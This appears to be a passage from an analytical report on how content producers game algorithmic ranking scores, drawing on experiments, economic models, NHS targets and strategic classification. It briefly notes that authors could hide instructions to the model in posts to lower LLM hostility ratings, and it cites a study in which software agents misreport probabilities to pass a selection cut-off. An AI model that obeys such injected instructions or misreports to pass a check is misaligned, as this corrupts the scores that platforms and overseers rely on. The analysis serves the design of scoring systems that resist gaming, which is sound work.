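Gaming was twice as easy for the person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for the person at the 10th, and self-described technical skill explained only a little of this difference. Björkegren and colleagues also found that the behaviours that were easiest to change on average varied most between people once money was at stake. Indicators that were easy to change therefore did the kind of damage that Frankel and Kartik describe, and most of the benefit of the new rule came from allowing for these differences between people.

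In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them in a particular way, such as a high earner. The app used a standard rule for some participants and a rule built around the estimated costs of gaming for others. It showed some participants the exact formula and an earnings calculator, and told the rest only what it was predicting.

For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The cost-based rule paid 0.54 cents for calls, but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents and moved some weight to evening texts. With a c of 0.035, and leaving evening texts aside, the standard rule gives people a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the cost-based rule about three fewer.

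The researchers measured how far the app's payments were from what they would have paid if they had known each person's true characteristics. Averaged over all the characteristics, the typical error was:

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built around costs | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule hidden, disclosing it raised error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while switching to the cost-based rule and disclosing it would raise error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). An earlier version of the paper put the second figure at about 8%. Compared with its own hidden version, the cost-based rule's error rose by about 11% when disclosed.

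When the formula was disclosed, the cost-based rule did better than the standard one across all characteristics together (p = .021), but the difference for income alone was not significant. When the formula was hidden, participants often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% after disclosure.

The rules were poor predictors from the start. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so predictions based on it had a typical error only a little over 1% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. It probably predicted some other characteristics better, such as how many texts a person sends. Even so, the experiment supports the claim that costs can be estimated and used more strongly than it supports applying the 23% or 9.3% figure to a platform's score.

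### Estimating the cost for posts

A platform could copy the experiment by hiring writers to lower the hostility scores of real posts and offering each writer a random amount per point. Some of the edits may be real improvements, whereas making extra calls for a week doesn't make a Kenyan richer, so every shift in the original experiment was gaming. The platform would therefore also have to survey readers of both versions and count only the part of the score change that their reactions don't explain. Repeating the exercise with writers who use a language model would show how much automation lowers c.

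The estimates would probably still be too high, because hired writers, like the participants in Nairobi, have little time and a small reward, whereas a party can spend months learning what works and then reuse it in every post. But hired writers have no followers to lose, so the platform would have to estimate the loss of followers separately.

A survey is cheaper than an experiment but much less informative. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only .30 with those measured in the experiment. Respondents greatly underestimated how much the costs differ between behaviours. Their answers implied that the most texts received in a day was about 1.4 times as costly to change as the number of texts sent, while the ratio in the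 experiment was about 100.

Even these rough guesses could be useful. Björkegren and colleagues report that, in simulations where the rule for income was disclosed, the typical error was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the survey made no real difference to the error.

Few companies estimate the cost of gaming. Most keep their rules secret and retrain them from time to time, while others drop any feature that looks easy to game. Dropping such a feature can discard useful information, whereas the cost-based rule can keep the feature at a lower weight. The same calculation extends to scores with many indicators, where one edit may change several of them.

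### When cheaper gaming raises quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) shows that a higher cost of gaming can be bad for the platform when a feed ranks by engagement, contrary to the assumption so far. In the paper's model, creators can invest in quality or in tricks such as clickbait and sensational language. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, and won't read a post if the tricks outweigh the quality.

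In a simple case of the model, let q be quality and g the amount of trickery. Engagement is q + g, the creator's cost is q + hg with h below 1, and the reader's benefit is q − g. Tricks raise engagement at a lower cost than quality does, so the creator adds them until q = g, where the reader's benefit is zero. Any more tricks would make the reader leave unless the creator also added quality.

A creator who spends 1 unit in total can afford quality of 1/(1 + h), which is 0.83 when tricks are cheap (h = 0.2) and 0.56 when they are expensive (h = 0.8). Total spending doesn't fall in this case, because creators compete just as hard for the same readers, so making tricks more expensive leaves less money for quality.

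Readers in this example gain nothing whether tricks are easier or harder to add, because creators add just enough of them to cancel out the extra quality. Immorlica and colleagues also found in a set of Twitter data that higher-quality posts tended to contain more tricks. That fits the idea that quality and tricks go together, but it doesn't test whether making tricks easier to add would raise quality.

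The result depends on readers noticing the gaming and leaving because of it, which is plausible for clickbait but much less so for a hostility score. An author who games that score by removing insults but keeping the hostile argument has made the post more polite, and few readers will leave over that. Some followers may miss the insults, but the author can't win them back by being less hostile. Readers would also have to value the improvement, but in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge they rated their experience slightly worse under the altered feeds.

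Immorlica and colleagues also assume that all creators face the same costs, which leaves out the damage from unequal ability. Among ordinary phone users in one Kenyan city, ability differed twofold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The gap between a lone activist and a national campaign is probably wider.

Their result could still apply to the engagement term in a feed that combines engagement with a construct score. A crackdown on clickbait might lower quality there, while making the hostility score harder to game should be much less likely to do so. The distinction also affects how open a platform should be about its ranking. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that disclosing an engagement metric might improve content by making tricks easier. For a construct score, the rise in error after disclosure in Kenya is probably the better guide, because in both cases there is no audience to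 punish the gaming.

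## Does measuring a construct through many indicators make it harder to game?

Adding indicators makes a score harder to game if producers have to fake each one separately, but it helps much less if a single edit changes several at once. The political rankings tested so far are vulnerable to such edits because one model rates every indicator from the text of the same post.

### Why separate indicators raise the cost

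In the one-indicator model, a producer who earns b per point and pays (c/2)d² for a shift of d points games the score by b/c. Now let the composite score be the average of n indicators, each of which needs its own edit at that same cost. Shifting one indicator by a point moves the average by only 1/n of a point, so the producer earns b/n for it. The producer stops where the next bit of shift costs as much as it brings in:

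cd = b/n, so d = b/(nc)

Every indicator shifts by this amount, and so does the average. With eight indicators, the producer gains an eighth as much as with one.

The effort needed to raise the average by a given amount is proportional to the number of indicators, n. A producer who wants to raise the average by D points uses the least effort by raising every indicator by D, which takes n(c/2)D². With c at 1, a one-point gain takes 0.5 units of effort with one indicator and 4 with eight. Raising only one of the eight would take 32 units, because the producer would have to raise it by eight points.

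Jia and colleagues added up their eight ratings instead of averaging them. Summing makes no difference if the reward for moving from one end of the scale to the other stays the same, because a point on the total is then worth an eighth as much as a point on the average.

### One edit, eight ratings

A shared weakness changes the result. Suppose that one kind of edit shifts every indicator by z points and costs (s/2)z². The average then shifts by the full z points, however many indicators there are, so the producer makes this edit until z = b/s. Adding the separate edits gives a total gain of:

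b/s + b/(nc)

More indicators shrink only b/(nc). The table sets b = 1, c = 1 and s = 2.

| Indicators | Gain, no shared weakness | Gain, shared weakness | Cost of one point, no shared weakness | Cost of one point, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.5125 | 40 | 0.98 |

Going from one indicator to eight multiplies the effort needed to gain a point by 8 without the shared weakness, but only by 2.4 with it. Adding more indicators can never bring the gain below 0.5, so a platform that already has eight would do better to work on the shared weakness. Doubling the indicators to 16 would cut the gain from 0.625 to 0.56, while doubling s would cut it to 0.375.

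The eight political variables share an obvious weakness, because most of the prompts list both name-calling and exaggeration as signs. Under the published rules, toning down the example post from the first section lowers all six of its ratings and takes the total from 16 to 9. That is only three points above the minimum, and removing those points would require separate changes to the one-sided argument and the claim that nobody can trust the other party.

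A platform could rewrite the prompts so that each one covers only its own sign, such as support for violence. This would raise s but lose information, because insults are a good guide to hostility in ordinary posts. The eight ratings would also still share some weaknesses, because they would all come from one model reading one text. An author could lower them together by moving the hostility into an image or by hiding instructions to the model in the post. A language model can also make a whole post sound civil in seconds, so automation may have lowered s more than any other cost.

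### Measuring by different methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every measurement reflects both the trait of interest and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires can agree because both capture the trait, or because the same people answer both in the same careless way. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree with each other, and more closely than measures of different traits by the same method do.

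Suppose a platform measures partisan animosity and social distrust, each by text rating and by reader survey. The two text ratings correlate at .70, but the text rating of animosity correlates at only .30 with the survey of animosity. If the two surveys also correlate at only .35, the .70 more likely comes mostly from the shared rating method than from a close relationship between the constructs. The correlation of .75 between GPT-4's and the human coders' totals can't show which explanation is right, because the model and the coders applied the same codebook to the same text.

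Campbell and Fiske were concerned with ordinary error, not with people trying to raise a score. But an error common to all measures of one kind is just what a producer can exploit with one edit, so their remedy applies to gaming as well. Suppose that a platform uses M methods, gives each an equal share of the weight, and finds that each has its own shared weakness with cost s. An edit that fools one method now moves the composite by only z/M, and the total gain becomes:

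b/(Ms) + b/(nc)

With the same numbers as before, eight indicators spread over four methods leave a gain of 0.25, while eighty indicators from a single method leave 0.51.

The weight has to be equal across methods, not across indicators. A platform that averaged eight text ratings and one reader survey would give text eight ninths of the weight. The gain from an edit that moves all the text ratings is b/s times the square of their combined weight, so it would still be 79% of its value without the survey. If text and the survey each had half the weight, the gain would be 25% of that value.

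The formula also assumes that no edit fools two methods at once, so the methods need to demand different things of a producer.

| Method | What a producer could do to game it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of the text | Reword the post, or put the hostility in an image | One edit can change many ratings |
| Survey of readers | Attract readers who already agree, or ask followers to answer kindly | Few answers per post |
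| Agreement among raters of opposed views | Run accounts that pose as the other side, or pad the feed with harmless posts | Few posts get enough ratings from both sides |
| Later outcomes, such as readers' warmth towards the other party | Influence which readers take part in the measurement | Slow, and far too noisy for a single post |

The toned-down political post would get past the text ratings. It might also get past a reader survey if most of its readers were the author's followers and found it fair. Raters from the other party would be harder to win over, because the post still says that nobody can trust them. X's Community Notes uses this kind of test, showing a reader-written note on a post only after people who usually disagree have rated the note helpful. To pass such a test honestly, the author would have to improve the post so that opponents could accept it.

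Partisans may exaggerate their ratings to pull the result their way, so the way a platform combines ratings matters. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging encourages this, but that no individual can gain by misreporting on a single question if the platform takes the median. The median offers little protection against a campaign that runs hundreds of accounts, though.

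Later outcomes are the hardest indicators to fake, because a producer would have to change what happens to readers or who gets measured. But in the experiment on X, a week of altered feeds changed readers' warmth towards the other party by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the effect of a single post would be too small to detect. A platform could at best estimate outcomes for producers with many posts and a large audience, or use outcomes to check whether the other indicators still work.

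These methods are not fully independent either. Politeness in a post probably improves a model's rating, a follower's survey answer and an opponent's judgement. Some of that improvement reflects a real change in how people experience the post, and some may be gaming that all three methods miss.

### How much weight should each indicator get?

So far, we have assumed that every indicator is equally accurate and equally hard to game. In practice, a platform would have to choose between, say, a precise text rating that is easy to game and a noisy survey that is not. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ian Ball, 2019) works out the best weights for a model much like this one.

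In Ball's model, each indicator has a natural value, which it would take without gaming, and each producer has a separate ability δⱼ to game indicator j. Shifting it by d costs d²/(2δⱼ), so δⱼ corresponds to 1/c. If the reward for a point of composite score is 1 and the indicator's weight is wⱼ, the producer shifts the indicator by wⱼδⱼ. The composite score then moves by:

wⱼ × wⱼδⱼ = wⱼ²δⱼ

An indicator's weight determines both how much effort a producer puts into gaming it and how much that gaming changes the score, so the effect of gaming grows with the square of the weight. Halving the weight cuts the effect to a quarter, while the indicator keeps half its influence on the score. This is also why many separate indicators help. If n indicators each have a weight of 1/n, their squared weights add up to 1/n, compared with 1 for a single indicator.

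Ball looks for the weights that bring the score closest to the construct after producers have gamed the indicators. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences between producers, not from the average level of gaming. When the indicators' natural errors are unrelated, and so are producers' abilities to game them, an indicator should get more weight if it is more accurate or if producers differ less in their ability to game it.

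In one of Ball's examples, two indicators each have as much random error as the construct has variation. Without gaming, both should get a weight of 0.33. If ability to game the second indicator varies twice as much as ability to game the first (standard deviations of 2 and 1), Ball's equations give weights of about 0.33 and 0.26. The second indicator still gets nearly four fifths of its original weight, so dropping it would waste a good deal of information.

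These weights work only if the platform does not refit them to the cleaner data. Ball shows that withholding the separate indicators helps. A measurement team could build the composite, while a ranking team that sees only the composite decides how strongly to rely on it. In the example, the measurement team's best weights are about 0.35 and 0.27. If the ranking team could see both indicators, it would re-estimate the weights at 0.33 and 0.29, and producers would respond by gaming the second indicator more. With only the composite, the ranking team can't make that change, and its best option is to use the score unadjusted.

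In Ball's model, some producers can be better than others at gaming every indicator, but they must game each one separately, so no single edit changes two at once. In a feed, one edit could change several text ratings, so it would be safer to set a combined weight for those ratings before dividing it among them. Ball also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to the construct. If the most hostile campaigns are the most skilled at gaming, easily gamed indicators should probably get even less weight.

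#### When gaming cancels out

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, come to what looks like the opposite conclusion: for users, the best weights don't depend on how easy an indicator is to game. They model a feed that combines predictions of behaviours such as clicks, likes and shares, with two producers competing to be ranked first for one user. Each behaviour has three properties:

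- value-faithfulness, which is how much more often the user does it with the better item than with the worse one;
- variance, which is the error in the platform's predictions of it;
- strategy-robustness, which is how much it costs producers to induce it by tricks.

Users do best when each behaviour is weighted in proportion to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. A behaviour that is twice as faithful as another but has four times the variance should get half the weight. Strategy-robustness doesn't affect the weights because both producers face the same costs and make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out. Milli and colleagues note that this would no longer hold if the effort improved the item.

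The disagreement with Ball is therefore about whether producers are equally good at gaming. Ability varied considerably among the phone users in Kenya, so Ball's assumption that it differs seems the better one for a feed. But even when gaming cancels out, producers waste effort keeping up with one another. Milli and colleagues find that producers are better off when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

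They also tried their weights on Facebook data covering about 70 million web addresses. They treated the "love" reaction as a sign that a user valued a link, and judged the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's widely viewed links. The weights that accounted for variance delivered more of this estimated value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own formula, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better news sites.

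The result is decent evidence that noise matters, especially since the researchers had not optimised for misinformation or site quality. It provides no evidence about gaming, because publishers in 2017 were responding to Facebook's weights rather than the new ones.

Noise and gaming pull the weights in opposite directions for the methods compared above. Suppose that a platform combines a text rating with a reader survey whose random error has four times the variance. Producers differ widely in their ability to game the text rating (a standard deviation of 2 in Ball's units) and cannot game the survey at all. Ball's equations then give these weights:

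| Situation | Text rating | Reader survey | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.44 | 0.11 | 4 to 1 |
| Gaming | 0.31 | 0.14 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Gaming, with three times the reward per point | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.1 to 1 |

Before a launch, when nobody is gaming the score, the survey seems hardly worth running. Once reach depends heavily on the score, the survey should get nearly as much weight as the text rating. A platform that chose its weights from pre-launch data would therefore rely too much on the text rating.

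### Averages, worst ratings and pass marks

If a platform averages the indicators, producers put most of their effort into the ones that are easiest to game, and high scores on those make up for low scores on the others. A platform could instead rank each post by its lowest-scoring indicator, so that the producer has to score well on all of them.

Suppose two indicators start at the same level, one easier to shift (c = 1) and one harder (c = 9), with b = 1. If the score is their average, the producer shifts the easier one by 0.5 and the harder one by 0.06, which raises the score by 0.28. If the score is the lower of the two, the producer has to raise both together, and the score rises by only 0.1.

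This advantage depends on the starting point. If the indicator that is easier to improve begins a full point or more below the other, the producer can ignore the harder one and gain a whole point, far more than under averaging. Ranking by the worst indicator also doesn't protect against a shared weakness, since one edit improves all the indicators together. In the earlier example, the toned-down post's worst rating falls from 3 to 2, which is halfway to the minimum. Its total falls seven tenths of the way to its minimum, so the worst-rating rule does only slightly better here.

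Random errors are a bigger problem when a post must pass every indicator. If each of eight indicators wrongly fails 5% of acceptable posts, and the errors are independent, 34% of acceptable posts fail at least one. Averaging partly cancels such errors out. GPT-4's ratings of undemocratic practices agreed with the human coders' ratings no better than chance, so if each variable had a veto, whether many posts passed would depend on the least reliable one.

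Requiring a pass mark on every indicator also means that a producer who just misses it can win the whole prize with a small edit. Suppose passing is worth $10 and c is 5. A post that is one point short on one indicator costs $2.50 to fix, while a post that is one point short on all eight costs $20, so the rule would deter only the second author. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the same incentive with software agents that report probabilities and are selected if they rank high enough. In the controlled cases, every agent that was just below the cut-off and able to cross it by misreporting stood to gain from doing so. A penalty for inaccurate reports reduced that share to 28%.

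The experiment on X used a looser cut-off, so the author of a post with exactly four factors could avoid demotion by removing the easiest one. Demoting every post with at least one factor would force the author to remove all four, but it would also demote much ordinary political argument. To keep the benefit of a worst-rating rule but avoid a sharp cut-off, a platform could lower a post's rank gradually as its worst rating rises, or combine the worst rating with the average.

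### How extra indicators can backfire

All these calculations hold b, the reward per point, constant, but a platform that trusts its score more will probably give it more influence over the feed. In the example with a shared weakness, going from one indicator to eight cuts the gain from 1.5 to 0.625 if b stays at 1. If the platform also triples b, the gain rises to 1.875, and producers game more than they did with one indicator. The gain returns to 1.5 when b is 2.4.

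Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, study markets where scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. They find that when gameable variation dominates a metric, making the metric partly less gameable can increase gaming, because trust in the metric rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. They stress that the result depends on how a market turns scores into rewards. A feed assigns positions rather than prices, so their finding is a reason to monitor how much reward each point of score brings, not a prediction that gaming will increase.

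The people who apply a rule can also undermine it. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) examines how governments decide who is poor enough for assistance. Officials often can't observe income, so they use a proxy means test, which infers poverty from visible indicators such as a family's housing or possessions. Statistically, more indicators should identify the poor more accurately. But the paper shows that if the officials are corruptible, adding indicators can make the actual allocation worse, because a more accurate rule may be harder to enforce.

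For example, a family that doesn't qualify might offer an official $5 for a benefit card when the official's fine for breaking the rule is $20. If the only criterion is whether the family owns a motorbike, an inspector might catch half of all violations, so the expected fine is $10 and the official refuses. If eligibility depends on a formula with a dozen items, the inspector has to repeat the whole interview and might catch one violation in ten. The expected fine falls to $2, so the official takes the money and the ineligible family gets the card, even though the formula would select recipients better if officials followed it.

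Niehaus and colleagues tested their theory with data on India's Below Poverty Line cards, which give households access to welfare schemes. Less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to hold a card, as expected if the rule had some effect. But both effects were weak and violations were widespread, so the cards favoured the poor much less than they would have under the official rule. Batabyal (2026), in *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income*, cites earlier survey research in Karnataka in which 75% of respondents said they had paid a bribe to get a card.

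The data support the premise that enforcement matters, but not the full conclusion. Niehaus and colleagues tested conditions that must hold for the trade-off to exist. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison in which a long list of indicators did worse than a short one.

The argument applies only partly to ranking. A language model cannot be bribed, and it applies eight prompts as easily as one. The closest equivalent to the Indian official is a platform employee who can adjust weights or grant exemptions. If a platform demoted posts by one published criterion, outsiders could notice that a favoured politician's posts had escaped. With eight weighted indicators from four methods, they would find it much harder to tell a favour from an honest technical change. Human raters could also be pressured or paid, so adding surveys and panels gives a campaign new people to influence.

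Enforcement also suffers if nobody can check the indicators. Only about 1% of the test posts showed any support for undemocratic practices, so an auditor would have to read about a hundred similar posts to find one example. Checking whether the model still rates that variable correctly could take thousands of posts. For the same number of human ratings, a platform can check eight variables on 1,000 posts or one overall judgement of hostility on 8,000. It could keep all eight variables in the automated score and ask its auditors only for the overall judgement, which is closer to what the score is supposed to measure.

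## Does it help if producers cannot predict how they will be scored?

The calculations in the last section assume that producers know the weights. A platform could instead use randomised weighting, choosing the weights or the scoring rule at random. In theory, this makes producers work on every indicator instead of only the easiest, but only if they dislike risk, and those who post often can average much of the risk away. Computer scientists have found another way to deter gaming with random decisions, which works even on producers who don't mind risk.

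### From civil service exams to hospital ratings

In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for unpredictable civil service examinations. If candidates can't know which part of the syllabus they will face, they have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes his argument that this makes "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

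Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, applied the same idea to English hospitals. From 2001, the government rated each National Health Service (NHS) organisation from zero to three stars every year. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*), and chief executives of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess them. In the third year, a new regulator responded to calls for transparency by publishing the list of targets before the ratings came out.

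By 2004, observers had noticed problems with the targets for waiting times, emergency departments and ambulance response times. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, later described two cases in detail:

- Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients were estimated to have lost their vision over two years as a result.
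- One target said that patients should be able to see a family doctor within two working days. Many practices met it by refusing to book anything further ahead, and 30% of patients in a survey said that they couldn't book three or more working days in advance.

Bevan and Hood proposed making targets and their relative weights less predictable. They illustrated the idea with a possibly apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. A manager who didn't know whether inspectors would weigh the nails or count them would have had to make a more sensible mix. But they also warned that too much unpredictability produces "fatalistic, lottery playing responses", and they wanted randomness only as part of a broader set of controls.

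The government never tested the proposal in the star ratings. It published the last set in July 2005, and in 2006 Bevan and Hood repeated the proposal, describing the performance measures as still "highly predictable to managers". The change in transparency between the second and third years might have allowed a rough comparison, but neither of their *BMJ* articles compares gaming before and after it.

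Random weights would probably have helped more in some of these cases than in others. If follow-up appointments might have counted towards the rating, the Bristol clinics would have taken a risk by cancelling them. The family doctors would have changed their booking rules only if advance booking had been among the possible targets. A manager who falsifies figures can falsify all of them, whatever the weights.

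### A coin flip between two tasks

Ederer and colleagues worked out when Bentham's argument holds. In their model, an employee has two tasks and the employer wants both done. One task is harder for the employee, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer can either announce a fixed rate of pay for each task, or toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns more.

Suppose a producer has ten hours a week. A unit of task A takes one hour and a unit of task B takes two. If the producer knows that the score is the average of the two outputs, they spend all ten hours on A. They make 10 units of A and none of B, for a score of 5.

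Now let a coin decide which task counts. The same plan gives a score of either 10 or 0. The average is still 5, but half the time the producer gets nothing. To represent a dislike of this risk, economists often use logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of the score is worth the same to the producer. The producer then chooses A and B to maximise:

½ ln A + ½ ln B, where A + 2B = 10

Moving an hour from A to B lowers the producer's utility by 1/A and raises it by 1/(2B), leaving aside the ½ on both sides. These amounts are equal when A = 2B, so the producer spends five hours on each task.

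| Rule | Attitude to risk | Units of A | Units of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equal weights | Any | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin flip | Risk-averse (logarithmic utility) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Coin flip | Mildly risk-averse (square-root utility) | 6.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Coin flip | Risk-neutral | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The coin flip balances the producer's effort, but total output falls by a quarter if the producer has logarithmic utility. A risk-neutral producer, who cares only about the average score, doesn't change their effort.

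The risk-averse producer is also worse off. Under the known rule, this producer gets a certain score of 5, while a coin flip between 5 and 2.5 is worth only as much to them as a certain score of about 3.5. In the model, the employer has to pay more to compensate for this risk. If a platform doesn't pay its producers, some of them might post less or leave.

Whether balance is worth the lost output depends on how much the employer needs both tasks. Ederer and colleagues write the employer's benefit, before pay, as:

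(δ × smaller output + larger output) / (δ + 1)

When δ is 1, only the total matters. As δ grows, the benefit depends more on the neglected task. In the example, the known rule and the coin flip with logarithmic utility are worth the same at δ = 2. At δ = 3, the known rule is worth 10/4, or 2.5, and the coin flip is worth 12.5/4, or about 3.1.

### When a known rule does better

Ederer and colleagues prove that a suitable transparent rule beats the coin flip if any one of three conditions holds:

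- **The employer knows which task each employee finds harder.** In the example, the employer could pay twice as much for B as for A. An hour would then earn the same on either task, so the producer would have no reason to neglect B. (The coin flip also loses if both tasks are equally hard, apart from a special case in which it ties.)
- **The employee isn't sufficiently risk-averse.** If the coin flip leaves all the effort on the easy task, it adds risk without improving the balance.
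- **The employer doesn't value balance enough.** The coin flip loses if δ is no larger than the ratio of the two tasks' costs, which is 2 in the example.

The employer's ignorance matters because employees who find B easier would respond to double pay for B by spending all their time on it. Offering a choice between double pay for A and double pay for B doesn't solve this, since each employee would choose double pay for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed linear pay rates gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

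A platform also can't easily tell what each producer finds easy, so the condition about hidden costs probably holds for most feeds. A national campaign with professional writers may find it easy to change its wording but hard to please readers from the other party, while a local activist might find the opposite. It is less clear that producers are risk-averse. A newspaper with a payroll to meet may well be, but a new account that needs one viral post to make its name might prefer a gamble. NHS managers who could lose their jobs over one bad rating had much more reason to play safe.

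The lottery also works only if it makes the weights of the two tasks very different. Suppose that instead of counting only one task, the platform gives the losing task a fraction k of the winning task's weight. In the model, an employee works on both tasks only if k is below 1 divided by the cost ratio, which is one half in the example. With logarithmic utility, the producer would ignore B until k fell below about 0.27. A platform might prefer small random adjustments to the weights because they barely disturb the feed, but in this example they would not get the producer to work on B.

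When one task gets all the weight, the remaining gap between the employee's efforts is:

gap = ln λ / (rb)

Here λ is the cost ratio, r is the employee's risk aversion and b is the pay per unit. The formula applies as long as the employee does some of both tasks. Doubling either r or b halves the gap, because either change makes the gamble less attractive to the employee. The coin flip works best when the two tasks are almost equally costly, or when employees are very risk-averse and there is little random error in measuring their work. In those cases, with the best choice of weights, the employer does nearly as well as if it knew each employee's costs.

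#### What changes when the tasks are edits to a post

In the model, both tasks are work the employer wants done, but a producer on a feed who spreads effort over eight indicators may be faking all eight. Spreading effort helps the platform only if some of the indicators are hard to raise without improving the post.

Producers face no risk from random weights if all the indicators share a weakness they can exploit. If the platform draws weights only for the text ratings, toning down the abusive political post from the first section still benefits its producer under nearly every draw. In the last section's model, an edit that shifts every indicator equally gains b/s whatever the weights are, provided they add up to 1.

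So a platform would do better to choose at random among different scoring methods than among similar text ratings. It might score posts by their wording one month and use raters from the opposing party another month. An author who only removed insults would score well in the first month and badly in the second.

Choosing the scoring method at random could also save money. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to jobs with many tasks, where the employer measures and rewards only a few tasks chosen at random. Surveys and panels of opposed raters are expensive, but a platform could use them on a random selection of producers and still give every producer a reason to take them seriously.

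### Why one draw has to cover many posts

Random scoring deters a producer from gaming only if each draw of the weights has a large effect on the producer's total. If the platform draws new weights for every post, a producer with many posts gains on some and loses on others, and the total becomes predictable.

Suppose the producer in the example writes 100 posts, spends ten hours on each, and faces a separate coin flip for each one. Putting all the hours into A gives an average total score of 500, with a standard deviation of 50, while splitting them evenly gives an average of 375. With the same coin flips, putting everything into A scores lower than splitting only if A counts for 33 or fewer of the 100 posts, which has a probability of less than 1 in 2,000.

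The next table gives the best choice for a producer with logarithmic utility who cares about the total score across all posts.

| Posts, each with its own draw | Units of A per post | Units of B per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

With ten posts, the producer again behaves almost as they did under the known rule, even though logarithmic utility exaggerates their fear of a total score of zero.

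One draw therefore has to cover all of a producer's posts for some period, such as a month. The period needs to be long compared with the time over which the producer can absorb losses. A media company that plans by the year could average out weekly draws, but a party that cares about a six-week campaign can't average out a draw that lasts for all six weeks. Using a single draw for all producers would prevent a campaign from averaging out separate draws for each account by spreading its posts over 50 accounts.

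But the longer a draw lasts, the more time producers have to work out which rule was drawn. Suppose the standard deviation of reach across posts equals its average, and matching the drawn rule raises a post's reach by 20%. A producer would need about 200 posts that match the rule and 200 that don't to see a difference twice its standard error. A party that posts 400 times a month could discover the rule by the end of the month, while an activist who posts once a day would need more than a year. If matching the rule raised reach by 40%, 50 posts of each kind would be enough.

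A randomly drawn rule must therefore stay in place long enough to be risky for producers, but not long enough for them to learn it. For the largest producers, there may be no period that meets both conditions, especially if they share what they learn. Changing the rule before they catch up is a form of rotation, which has its own problems. If only small producers fail to work out the rule, drawing it at random would also widen the differences in gaming ability that do the most damage to a score.

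#### Hiding a rule is different from drawing one

Evidence on how people respond to uncertain incentives comes mostly from related cases. In Kenya, hiding the formula led to smaller errors than disclosing it, but the formula was fixed, so participants could in principle have learned it, though they faced it only briefly. With a random draw, producers can't predict the result even if they know exactly how the draw works.

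Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, ran field and laboratory experiments on incentives that were hard to understand. The complexity hid some features of the incentives from workers, who put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, and this improved efficiency in that setting. The result suggests that confusion can sometimes serve an employer, but the experiments didn't test whether risk makes people balance their effort. A platform also couldn't count on the confusion lasting, since professional campaigns can hire people to analyse the rule.

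### Random decisions that deter gaming without risk aversion

Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies how to sort people who can alter what the classifier sees. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) show that a random decision can work better than a fixed one even if nobody minds risk. Their simplest example is easy to apply to a feed.

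Suppose half of all posts are hostile and half are mild. Avoiding demotion is worth $10 to a producer, and it costs $5 to disguise a hostile post so that the scorer can't distinguish it from a mild one. If the platform demotes every post that looks hostile, every producer of a hostile post pays for the disguise, and the platform demotes nothing. It treats only the mild half of the posts correctly, which is no better than having no rule.

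Now suppose that the platform demotes only half of the posts that look hostile, chosen at random. Disguising a hostile post raises its chance of escaping demotion from 50% to 100%, which is worth $5 on average. That is no more than the disguise costs, so authors leave their posts as they are. The platform treats all the mild posts and half of the hostile ones correctly, so it is right 75% of the time.

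If a disguise costs c and escaping demotion is worth b, the platform can demote a share c/b of the openly hostile posts without triggering gaming. When the two kinds of post are equally common, the share it treats correctly is:

½ + ½ × c/b

If language models cut the cost of disguising a hostile post from $5 to $1, the platform can demote only 10% of openly hostile posts, and its accuracy falls to 55%. Randomness lets the platform make the best use of the existing cost of gaming but doesn't increase it.

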